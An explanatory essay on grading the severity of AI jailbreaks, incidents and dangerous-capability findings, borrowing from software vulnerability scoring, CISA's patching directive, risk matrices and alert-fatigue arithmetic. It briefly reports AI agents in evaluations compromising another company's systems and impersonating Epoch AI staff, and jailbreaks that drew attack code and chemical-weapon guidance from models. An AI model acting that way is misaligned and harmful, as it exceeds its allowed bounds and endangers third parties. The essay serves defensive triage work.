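# Scoring the severity of AI incidents, jailbreaks and dangerous-capability findings

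## What severity scores are for and how they fail

A severity score is a grade for how much harm a reported problem has done, or would do if someone exploited it. Software companies have graded security flaws this way for about two decades, with a number from 0 to 10 or a level such as Low, High or Critical. AI developers and regulators are now starting to grade problems in AI systems, partly because they receive so many reports. In September, Mills reported for the news site Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If there were 30,000 reports and each took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Severity scores are meant to speed up triage, which is the sorting of reports by how soon they need action.

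### The reports and who receives them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported one in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack; the researchers' report led to a brief suspension of the model.

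A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can give serious help with a severely harmful task, or carry out the task itself, whether or not anyone bypassed its safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that months before Fable 5 was released, Anthropic warned that its model Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical software. The company gave the next version, Mythos 5, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. How severe a jailbreak can be depends on which capabilities the safeguards were blocking. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 could in principle be severe.

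An incident is something that has already happened. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes one from summer 2026, in which security researchers at OpenAI ran an evaluation with too few safeguards and the models compromised another AI company's systems. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 that were probably near misses. During an outside party's evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff, but they did not access any private data.

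The line between an incident and a near miss is unclear. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, which might well include impersonating somebody's staff. Its widest term, "flaw", covers any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed.

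A jailbreak report usually goes to the developer's own safety team, if it goes anywhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for such reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Regulators deal more with incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems, and New York State has its own new regulation.

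An outside coordinator can also pass the report on to every company it concerns. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for software since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains how the centre now does it for AI. A reporter fills in a form on FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, and chooses where to send the report. Experts at CERT/CC review the reports they receive and, if a flaw warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI in July, the tool delivered reports to only a few organisations.

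Scorers often have little information about the incident. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels and found forms with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and the user's location, yet most forms ask only for the model's name or provide a free-text box. Longer forms would give scorers more information but discourage people from reporting.

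### Severity, likelihood and priority

Severity is how bad the harm is, or would be if someone exploited the flaw. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens within a stated time, such as the next 30 days. Priority is a report's place in the queue, which depends on severity, likelihood and what anyone can do about the problem.

Suppose a hospital learns of two flaws. One would let an attacker switch off the ventilators, but only from a control machine that is kept in a locked room and has no network connection. The other exposes patients' appointment times on the hospital's website, and criminals already use them every day to write convincing fraud messages. The ventilator flaw is far more severe, but the website flaw is far more likely to hurt someone this week, so a sensible hospital fixes the website first and then fixes the ventilator flaw before anyone connects the control machine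 to a network.

Jailbreaks also differ both in how much harm they enable and in how many people can use them. A researcher may have spent months finding a technique that gets expert-level attack code out of a model and told only the developer, while a much weaker technique may be widely shared on social media. The same jailbreak also creates quite different risks in different settings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that has autonomous access to production infrastructure.

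Some scales combine severity with likelihood. Anthropic has drafted a five-level Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, whose points depend partly on what a jailbreak gives an attacker and partly on how easily an attacker could obtain and use it. A CJS level is therefore partly a measure of priority, despite the scale's name. Information on likelihood is also harder to get than it should be. Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they badly need to know whether a reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

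Software security has separate tools for these jobs. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. In current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High and scores from 9.0 are Critical, according to the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the base score, the part most people see, measures severity and not risk. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS covers every published vulnerability and its scores change daily, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023).

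The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have used, or tried to use, in real attacks. A published demonstration of an attack is not enough for an entry under the criteria in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a number. In the CISA (2022) version, the user answers questions about current exploitation, technical impact, whether an attack can be automated, and the consequences for the organisation's mission and for public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, which are Track, Track\*, Attend and Act. CERT/CC designed SSVC for stakeholders with different needs, so two organisations may rightly reach different decisions about the same flaw.

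The people who use these tools often work in or alongside a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, usually around the clock, reads the alerts from its monitoring software and decides which to pursue. Anthropic announced a similar team for jailbreaks in June 2026, to monitor its main submission channels day and night.

Scoring tools can agree on the same flaws little more than chance would produce. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four systems (CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a machine-learning score named the Exploitability Index) to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Agreement between different systems never rose above 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Only five flaws appeared in all four systems' top 100.

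Some of this is expected, because CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures likelihood, so the ventilator flaw and the website flaw should rank in opposite orders on the two scores. Problems arise when an organisation treats either score as a priority. US federal policy has moved away from doing so. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to decide what to patch first by whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attack can run automatically and how much control it would give the attacker. The order allows agencies to patch lower-risk flaws later.

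### Scoring too high and scoring too low

The terms for describing how well a set of scores works are easiest to explain with numbers. If 10 out of 1,000 reports truly need urgent action, the base rate, meaning the share of all reports that need it, is 1%. Suppose a scorer flags 9 of those 10 as urgent but also wrongly flags one in ten of the other 990. That makes 99 false alarms, so the urgent pile holds 108 reports.

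Recall is the share of reports needing action that the scorer flagged, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that needed action, in this case 9 out of 108, or about 8%. (Papers on EPSS, beginning with *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), use "coverage" for recall and "efficiency" for precision.) If the same scorer receives 1,000 reports of which 100 are urgent, it flags 90 of the urgent ones along with 90 false alarms, and precision rises to 50% even though the scorer is no better. When urgent reports are rare, most of the reports that even a fairly careful scorer flags are false alarms.

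Calibration means that stated probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster gives many flaws a 10% chance of exploitation, attackers should exploit about one in ten of them. Severity levels are calibrated when the harm matches the label, so that reports marked Critical turn out worse than reports marked High. Score inflation is a drift or bias towards high scores, until a high score carries little information. Alert fatigue occurs when people receive many alerts that need no action and become less attentive and responsive as a result.

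Scoring too high can make urgent reports hard to find among others with the same label. When Koscinski and colleagues divided the CVSS range into ten equal steps, more than half of the 600 Microsoft flaws fell in the top three steps that held any flaws. The equivalent steps of EPSS held four flaws. The same paper cites a survey of over 600 cybersecurity professionals in which 63% said they could not act on the large number of alerts they received, and 67% felt they lacked the time to deal with every vulnerability. These self-reports don't show how many serious alerts anyone missed.

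Even careful raters can inflate severity scores. A rater who marks a grave report Low may have to answer for a disaster, whereas marking a harmless one Critical wastes a few hours of a colleague's time. Rounding up therefore looks like the responsible choice for any single doubtful report, but when everyone does it, the Critical label no longer distinguishes grave reports from harmless ones.

A scorer can also fail by scoring too low, which delays the response to a serious report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The message included redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. xAI may never have scored the report, which would leave the sender waiting just as a low score would. It may also have acted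 on the report without saying so.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the problem extends across developers. Each developer grades jailbreaks by its own rubric, often unpublished, and a finding that one rates as most severe may get a very low rating from another. Developers also advertise how well their models withstand attack, which gives them a reason to grade low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this dispute, because they find and report jailbreaks themselves and want an independent body to do the grading. But the incentive they describe is plain enough, and researchers hoping for a bounty have a reason to push for higher grades.

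False alarms can themselves delay urgent reports, so accepting more of them doesn't ensure that nothing is missed. The scorer in the example above had a recall of 90%. But if the staff can read only 40 of the 108 flagged reports that day, and nothing in the label helps them choose, they will reach on average three or four of the nine urgent ones, and the rest will wait as they would have with a score of Low.

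### Where software is a poor guide

That arithmetic is the same for software and AI reports. Other lessons from software security depend on things that AI mostly lacks, above all a record of outcomes. Each published software flaw has a public identifier, and defenders watch for attempts to exploit the flaw, so they can check later whether a flaw with a high score led to attacks.

The record of AI incidents is thin. Matias and Zhang note that after the OpenAI evaluation went wrong, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon thinks it likely that many AI flaws have gone unreported, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they do receive with competitors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals who used jailbreaks, and reports that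 the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, but nobody can work out a rate of misuse from individual accounts like these. The harms that worry people most, such as a chemical attack planned with a model's help, are rarer still, so a forecast of a 1% chance per year could be badly wrong for a long time without anyone being able to tell.

A jailbreak's severity score can also go out of date because the baseline changes. Anthropic's draft measures capability gain, which is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would score as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same discovery today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Unlike a CVSS base score, a jailbreak score depends on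 what other tools can do, so it needs a date, and someone has to revisit it as other models improve.

A software company can usually remove a flaw by issuing a patch, an update that users install, but jailbreaks are seldom fixed as cleanly. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. In a separate statement on access to its models, Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The difficulty of fixing individual jailbreaks is disputed. Google has said that fixing such issues takes long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a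 few examples.

Developers may be able to fix even less when the problem is a dangerous capability. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer cannot recall it.

This difference changes how the lack of a fix should affect a score. CISA adds a flaw to KEV only when there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. Anthropic's draft treats the lack of a near-term mitigation as a possible reason to raise a jailbreak's level. Both rules suit their users. Federal agencies consult KEV to learn what to update or disconnect, and an entry without a remedy would give them nothing to do. A developer without a quick fix can still restrict who uses the model, and the longer the fix will take,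 the stronger the case for doing so at once.

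## Deciding what each severity level should set in motion

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can respond in only a few ways: suspend access to the model, patch the safeguards, notify a regulator, watch for misuse, or file the report. To connect these actions to a severity scale, it can either list the actions first and define a level for each, or score every report on a general measure of harm and then decide what each score should trigger.

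Scoring first has some advantages. One analyst can score a flaw and thousands of organisations can reuse the score, as they do with CVSS. Scores also stay valid when the response plan changes. If a team hires more staff and starts fixing High reports within a week instead of a month, it doesn't have to regrade old reports. And scorers have less reason to shade a score if they don't know what it will trigger. If everyone knows that Critical means suspending a profitable model, some people will find reasons to write High.

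A general severity score often includes distinctions that nobody uses and omits ones that people need. If a team treats a 7.5 and an 8.5 identically, it gains nothing by arguing over which is correct. Two flaws that both score 9.0 may need different responses if criminals are already exploiting one and no attacker can reach the other. A team that starts by listing its possible responses can merge levels that lead to the same response and see which facts it needs to choose between responses.

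Starting from the actions therefore seems better, provided the scorer also records how severe the harm would be. The resulting level depends on likelihood and on what anyone can do about the problem, so it measures priority. An organisation with different actions available can reuse the severity judgement but not the level.

### SSVC as a decision tree

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) started from actions when they designed SSVC. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, they offered it as a way to avoid some of the problems with CVSS. They called their decision trees an "informed hypothesis" and invited others to test them.

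In the version CISA (2022) adopted, exploitation is rated as none, a published demonstration or real attacks. Automation is a yes or a no, technical impact is partial or total control, and the consequences for mission and public well-being are low, medium or high. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 paths, each ending in one of the four decisions. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track\* adds closer monitoring. Attend means telling supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. Act means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

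The hospital's ventilator flaw leads to Track\*. An attack would give total control and have grave consequences, but nobody is exploiting the flaw, and attackers can't automate an attack on a machine in a locked room. The website flaw gives attackers only partial control, but criminals are already exploiting it and can automate the attack. If the hospital rates the consequences as medium, this flaw leads to Attend, so the website comes first. If someone then connected the ventilators' control machine to the internet and attackers could automate the attack, the ventilator flaw would move up to Attend before anyone had exploited it. People who disagree with a decision can point to the answer they dispute, which is hard to do with a score of 8.1.

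Someone still had to decide where each of the 36 paths should end, and other organisations may reasonably choose differently. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages them to adapt the trees but advises them not to change the questions or their definitions. The outcomes depend on what the user can do. In CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, a coordinator's triage tree can end in declining a report, tracking it or coordinating a response, because a coordinator can't patch anyone's software. Organisations that supply or run software have a Defer outcome, which means "do not act at present". CERT/CC expects many of them to fix deferred flaws eventually, perhaps within 90 days.

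### The US federal deadlines

US federal policy used to base patching deadlines on severity scores. A 2019 CISA order gave agencies 15 days to fix a flaw that CVSS rated Critical on an internet-facing system, and 30 days for one rated High. A 2021 order added deadlines for every flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) summarises these as 14 days for newer flaws and six months for older ones. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced both orders with Binding Operational Directive 26-04.

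CISA dropped the CVSS deadlines because a severity label alone isn't enough to decide what an agency should fix first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (2026). In *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA adds that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Defenders were already behind on patching. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose to 43 days, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon cited by two CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

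For each flaw on each system, an agency now answers the directive's four yes-or-no questions: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives total rather than partial control.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reproduces the directive's deadlines for all 16 combinations of answers. "Check" here means a forensic search for signs of a break-in, which is needed because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

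| | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposed nor automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Exposed only | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Automatable only | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Exposed and automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days + check |

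Secondary accounts disagree about which flaws have a three-day deadline. Tenable wrote that every KEV flaw giving total control has one, but agencies have 14 days to fix such a flaw if the system is not exposed and attackers can't automate the attack. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes only the case with four yes answers. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes Chris Butera of CISA telling reporters that three or more yes answers mean three days, which matches the table. With fewer than three, the count alone doesn't determine the deadline. A flaw whose only yes is KEV has a 14-day deadline, while one whose only yes is total control can wait for the next upgrade.

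Of the four questions, only the one about total control concerns severity. Changing its answer from no to yes, with the others held fixed, shortens the deadline in four of eight cases, compared with seven of eight for the KEV question.

The difference from CVSS showed on 26 August, when CISA added six flaws to KEV. ComplianceHub, a compliance news site, reports that agencies had three days to fix two of them and 14 days to fix the other four. One of the three-day flaws, in Citrix's NetScaler network appliances, had a CVSS score of 8.8, which is High rather than Critical. One of the 14-day flaws dated from 2015 and was useful only to attackers who already had access to the machine.

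For the three-day level with a check, CISA recommends a timetable that starts when a flaw enters KEV, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Within two hours, an agency works out whether the flaw needs a forensic check. Over the first day, it saves evidence that would vanish when a computer loses power, and only then applies the patch. It produces a report by the end of the third day. A developer responding to a jailbreak has a similar reason to save its usage logs before changing the safeguards.

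### Doubts about the deadlines

Many practitioners welcomed the approach but doubted that the deadlines could be met. Wiley's lawyers called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, points out that the deadlines are in calendar days, so the weekend counts when a flaw becomes public on a Friday, and that large organisations often need a board to approve changes. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on a deadline that was only two days away.

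Butera replied that CISA had considered what agencies could manage and had avoided a 24-hour deadline for that reason. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This is encouraging, but it is only one agency, and 1% can still be a lot of work. An agency with 100,000 open vulnerabilities would have 1,000 urgent ones. Instead of patching a system, agencies can disable it or take it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*).

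Agencies also need answers to the four questions. CISA committed to publishing answers to three of them for every flaw, leaving agencies to determine exposure themselves. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that CISA's data covered only 45.8% of published flaws when the directive came out. Garrity's employer sells the missing data. Coverage may also have improved since then, because the NVD planned to start including these answers a week later.

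Rules that assume the worst when an answer is unknown can bring back score inflation. According to the software vendor Automox, CISA treats a system as exposed unless the agency can show otherwise. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't. Each rule is sensible by itself, but a provider that followed both and knew neither answer would start in the bottom row of the table, where three of the four entries are three days.

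Wrong answers can cause the opposite problem. When Citrix released its NetScaler patch on 30 June, it described a memory error that could make the appliance unstable, which sounds like partial control at most. If an agency had also judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack, it would have had 60 days under the table, until 29 August. On 14 August researchers showed that an attacker could take over the appliance without logging in, and attacks began soon afterwards. Someone therefore needs to revisit early answers.

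Other critics think the questions leave out too much. Sunil Gottumukkala, who runs the security company Averlon, told Infosecurity Magazine that knowing about exploitation is half the job and "the other half is whether it matters in your environment." The directive has no equivalent of SSVC's question about mission and well-being, so a server that displays the canteen menu has the same deadline as one that pays benefits if the other answers match. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust complained in SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* that nobody has to ask whether the flawed component lies on a path to more privileged accounts. In Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"*, CISA says it concentrates on exposed systems because attackers inside a network mostly use stolen passwords and weak settings, which patches don't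 address.

Agencies must meet the deadlines in every case from about 7 December 2026, so it is too early to judge compliance. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that over 75% of federal civilian agencies missed the deadline in an earlier directive, and that the inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to compel them. That directive was about cloud security, so it is weak evidence on how fast agencies patch, but the enforcement problem is the same. FedRAMP has more leverage, because it can revoke the certification of cloud providers that haven't adopted its matching rules by 7 March 2027. An AI developer's safety team could have the same problem as CISA if it can label a jailbreak Critical but can't order anyone to suspend the model.

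### Risk matrices

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a level in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different risks share a cell. He also showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

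Suppose a matrix defines Medium likelihood as a probability of 10% to 50%, and Medium severity as a loss of 100 to 1,000 staff hours. Report A describes a 9% chance of losing 900 hours, an expected loss of 81 hours. Report B describes an 11% chance of losing 110 hours, an expected loss of about 12. Both are Medium on severity, but A is Low on likelihood and B is Medium, so B ranks higher even though A's expected loss is almost seven times as large.

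Cox found that risk matrices do worst when common hazards tend to be mild and grave ones rare, and that they can then do worse than random choice. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide probability and loss at 0.5, with loss measured as a share of the worst possible. A hazard with probability 0.7 and loss 0.05 would be rated Medium because its probability is high, but its expected loss is 0.035. A hazard with probability 0.4 and loss 0.35 would be rated Low, but its expected loss is 0.14, four times as large. AI reports may well follow this pattern if weak jailbreaks spread widely while the most dangerous ones stay with a few skilled people.

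Defenders reply that a matrix is a tool for screening and discussion, and that people without good numbers have to use something. Nijs Jan Duijm's *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015) accepted many of the criticisms but argued for better design, including continuous scales where possible. Cox also gave design rules, such as never letting a top-level cell share an edge with a bottom-level one. These changes prevent some gross errors, but they don't help when two scorers mean different things by "likely", a problem Cox also criticized.

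CISA's table is as coarse as a matrix, so it will also put unequal risks in the same cell. Its main advantage is that scorers can look up some of the answers. Two people who check whether a flaw is in KEV will agree, while "medium likelihood" could mean 5% to one of them and 40% to the other.

### When acting is worth the cost

If probabilities are available, there is a simple rule for choosing actions: act when the probability of the harm times the loss exceeds the cost of acting. Dividing by the loss gives a threshold for the probability,

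p > C / L,

where p is the probability, C the cost of acting and L the loss. If a check costs 20 staff hours and a miss costs the equivalent of 10,000, the threshold is 20 / 10,000, so the team should check any report with a probability above 0.2%. (These numbers are invented.) The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If the check would prevent only half of it, the threshold doubles to 0.4%.

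Each action has its own threshold. Suspending the model might mean losing the equivalent of 2,000 hours, in which case it would make sense only if the probability is above 20%. A report with a 5% probability is worth checking but doesn't justify a suspension unless the check raises the probability above 20%. For moderate losses, the rule is a decent way to derive severity levels from actions.

This method breaks down for catastrophes. If the loss is equivalent to a billion hours, the probability needed to justify a check falls to one in 50 million, and the probability needed to suspend the model falls to one in 500,000. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million report from a one-in-a-hundred-million report. A scorer who can't rule out the higher probability would have to mark nearly every report that touches on weapons as urgent. Checking 30,000 such reports at 20 hours each would take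 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of one person's work.

Anyone deciding whether to act on a report should count the harm from neglecting the others, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold then depends on what else is in the queue and how many people are there to read it, so setting the levels requires some limit on staff time as well as probability and loss.

### A decision table for AI reports

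A developer could avoid estimating tiny probabilities by asking factual questions, as CISA does. The table below is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It uses four questions:

- **Severe gain:** would the jailbreak or capability give attackers serious help towards mass casualties or comparable harm, beyond what existing tools give them?
- **Misuse:** is there evidence that someone has already used it to cause harm?
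- **Reach:** has the method spread, or could an ordinary user reproduce it?
- **Quick fix:** can the developer block it within days without suspending the model?

| Severe gain | Misuse | Reach | Quick fix | Action | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Yes | Patch today, search logs, notify the regulator | Critical |
| Yes | Yes | Either | No | Suspend access today, search logs, notify the regulator | Critical |
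| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Patch within 3 days | High |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Limit access to vetted users within 3 days | High |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Patch within 14 days | Medium |
| Yes | No | No | No | Watch for spread; limit access if there is no fix in 14 days | Medium |
| No | Yes | Either | Yes | Patch within 14 days | Medium |
| No | Yes | Either | No | Watch and review monthly | Low |
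| No | No | Either | Either | File | None |

Any legal deadline for notifying a regulator takes priority. Suspending access to a model achieves little once people have downloaded it, so the developer would have to warn whoever can defend against the misuse.

The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, which drew out guidance on a chemical weapon, is a hard case for this table. The answer to the severe-gain question is probably yes, and there was no public sign of misuse. If only the finder could reproduce the method, the level is Medium and the developer has 14 days. Many people would find that too slow, since someone else may discover the same method. They could shorten the deadline to three days without changing the questions, much as CERT/CC recommends for SSVC.

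The answers are harder to get than for software vulnerabilities. There is no public catalogue of exploited jailbreaks like KEV, so a "no" under misuse often means that nobody has looked. Treating every unknown as a yes would push reports towards Critical. A developer could instead make investigation a separate action, for example by giving one analyst a day to search the logs or try to reproduce the method before anyone assigns a level.

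## Matching the number of urgent alerts to the people who read them

If each investigation takes an analyst a day, two analysts who each work 20 days a month can investigate 40 reports a month. If their team marks 200 reports as urgent that month, they will still investigate only 40, and the label won't help them choose which. The number of reports marked urgent should therefore depend partly on how many people can investigate them.

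### A loose rule and a tight rule

Suppose a team receives 400 reports a month, of which 10 are truly urgent, and can investigate only 40. (These numbers are hypothetical.) A loose rule flags 200 reports, including 9 of the urgent ones, and a tight rule flags 40, including 7. The loose rule has better recall, at 90% against 70%. But if the team picks 40 of the 200 flagged reports at random, it will find on average 40 × 9 / 200 = 1.8 urgent ones. With the tight rule, the team can investigate all 40 flagged reports and find 7 urgent ones.

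*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. Here it would be 80% of flagged reports under the loose rule and zero under the tight one, a difference that recall alone would not show.

More staff would change the answer:

| Investigations per month | Urgent reports found, loose rule | Urgent reports found, tight rule |
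|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 156 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 200 | 9 | 7 |

The loose rule overtakes the tight one at about 156 investigations a month, which would take nearly eight analysts.

A loose rule can also be better with only two analysts, if they can dismiss most false alarms quickly. Spending six minutes on each of 200 reports takes 20 hours, the time needed for two or three full investigations. If that quick review ranks eight of the nine urgent reports among the top 37, the team finds eight instead of seven. A loose rule also makes sense when the flag triggers an action that needs no analyst, such as saving usage logs before the system deletes them, because saving 191 sets of logs unnecessarily costs very little.

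The choice is hardest when the tight rule misses the worst reports. The three urgent reports it misses might all involve a new kind of misuse that nobody had in mind when writing the rule, and one of them might be a thousand times as harmful as the others. If the loose rule flags that report, picking flagged reports at random gives it a one-in-five chance of being investigated, while the tight rule gives it none. The loose rule would then be the better choice, even though the team would find fewer urgent reports with it. As a compromise, the team could use the tight rule but spend five of its 40 investigations on reports the rule didn't flag. It would give up about 0.9 of the seven urgent reports it would otherwise find in an average month, which is a fairly large loss for a precaution.

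The team also needs slack. If reports arrive independently and the tight rule flags an average of 40 a month, it will flag more than 40 in almost half of all months. If it flags an average of 30, it will exceed 40 in only about one month in thirty. Real reports probably arrive in clusters, because a jailbreak that spreads on social media will prompt many people to report it in the same week. The team would therefore need more slack than these figures suggest.

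### Why tight rules are hard to build

The main difficulty is that when attacks are rare, even fairly accurate detection software can produce mostly false alerts. Stefan Axelsson explained this in a 2000 paper about software that detects intruders on computer networks. Suppose the software examines 10,000 events, of which 100 are attacks. If it detects 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless events, it produces 90 true alerts and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 90 / 585, or about 15%.

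In general,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)),

where r is recall, b is the base rate and f is the false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless events that set off an alert. When b is small, f matters much more than r. If the software caught every attack, precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it kept its 90% recall but cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, precision would rise to 48%. And if only 10 of the 10,000 events were real, the original software would produce nine true alerts and about 500 false ones, for a precision of under 2%.

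Even with the tight rule in the staffing example, 33 of the 40 flagged reports aren't urgent. To keep false alarms that low, the rule has to leave more than 91% of the non-urgent reports unflagged.

Axelsson's arithmetic suggests that people who write severity scales have at least as much reason to worry about what each criterion lets into the top level as about what the top level leaves out. They tend to add criteria for fear of leaving something out. Suppose a developer adds "the answer mentions a dangerous pathogen" to its definition of Critical. This might catch one more urgent report a year, but it would also cause a lot of students' harmless homework questions to be rated Critical.

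### What analysts mean by a false positive

In 2013, hackers used malware to steal customers' card data from the US retailer Target. The company's newly installed detection software raised an alarm about the malware. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) use this case to introduce the problem of analysts fatigued by too many false alarms. It's only one case, though, and nobody can be sure that fatigue was the reason.

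Researchers surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 people in seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Participants gave widely varying estimates of how many alerts turn out to be real. One said one in 100, and another said one in four.

The 99% in the title is one interviewee's description of their own team's alarms. When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, they found that analysts used the term for two things. One is a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security has happened. For example, one centre had a customer that sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data from a database.

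The other is a benign trigger, where the alarm is correct but the organisation has a legitimate reason to ignore it. One tool kept reporting outdated versions of Java, and it was right every time, but many companies knowingly run old versions. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

Many jailbreak reports are probably benign triggers as well. A report may correctly show that a prompt gets past a model's safeguards, but the answer it extracts may be in any chemistry textbook. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove this report, because the detection was right, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which true findings require action.

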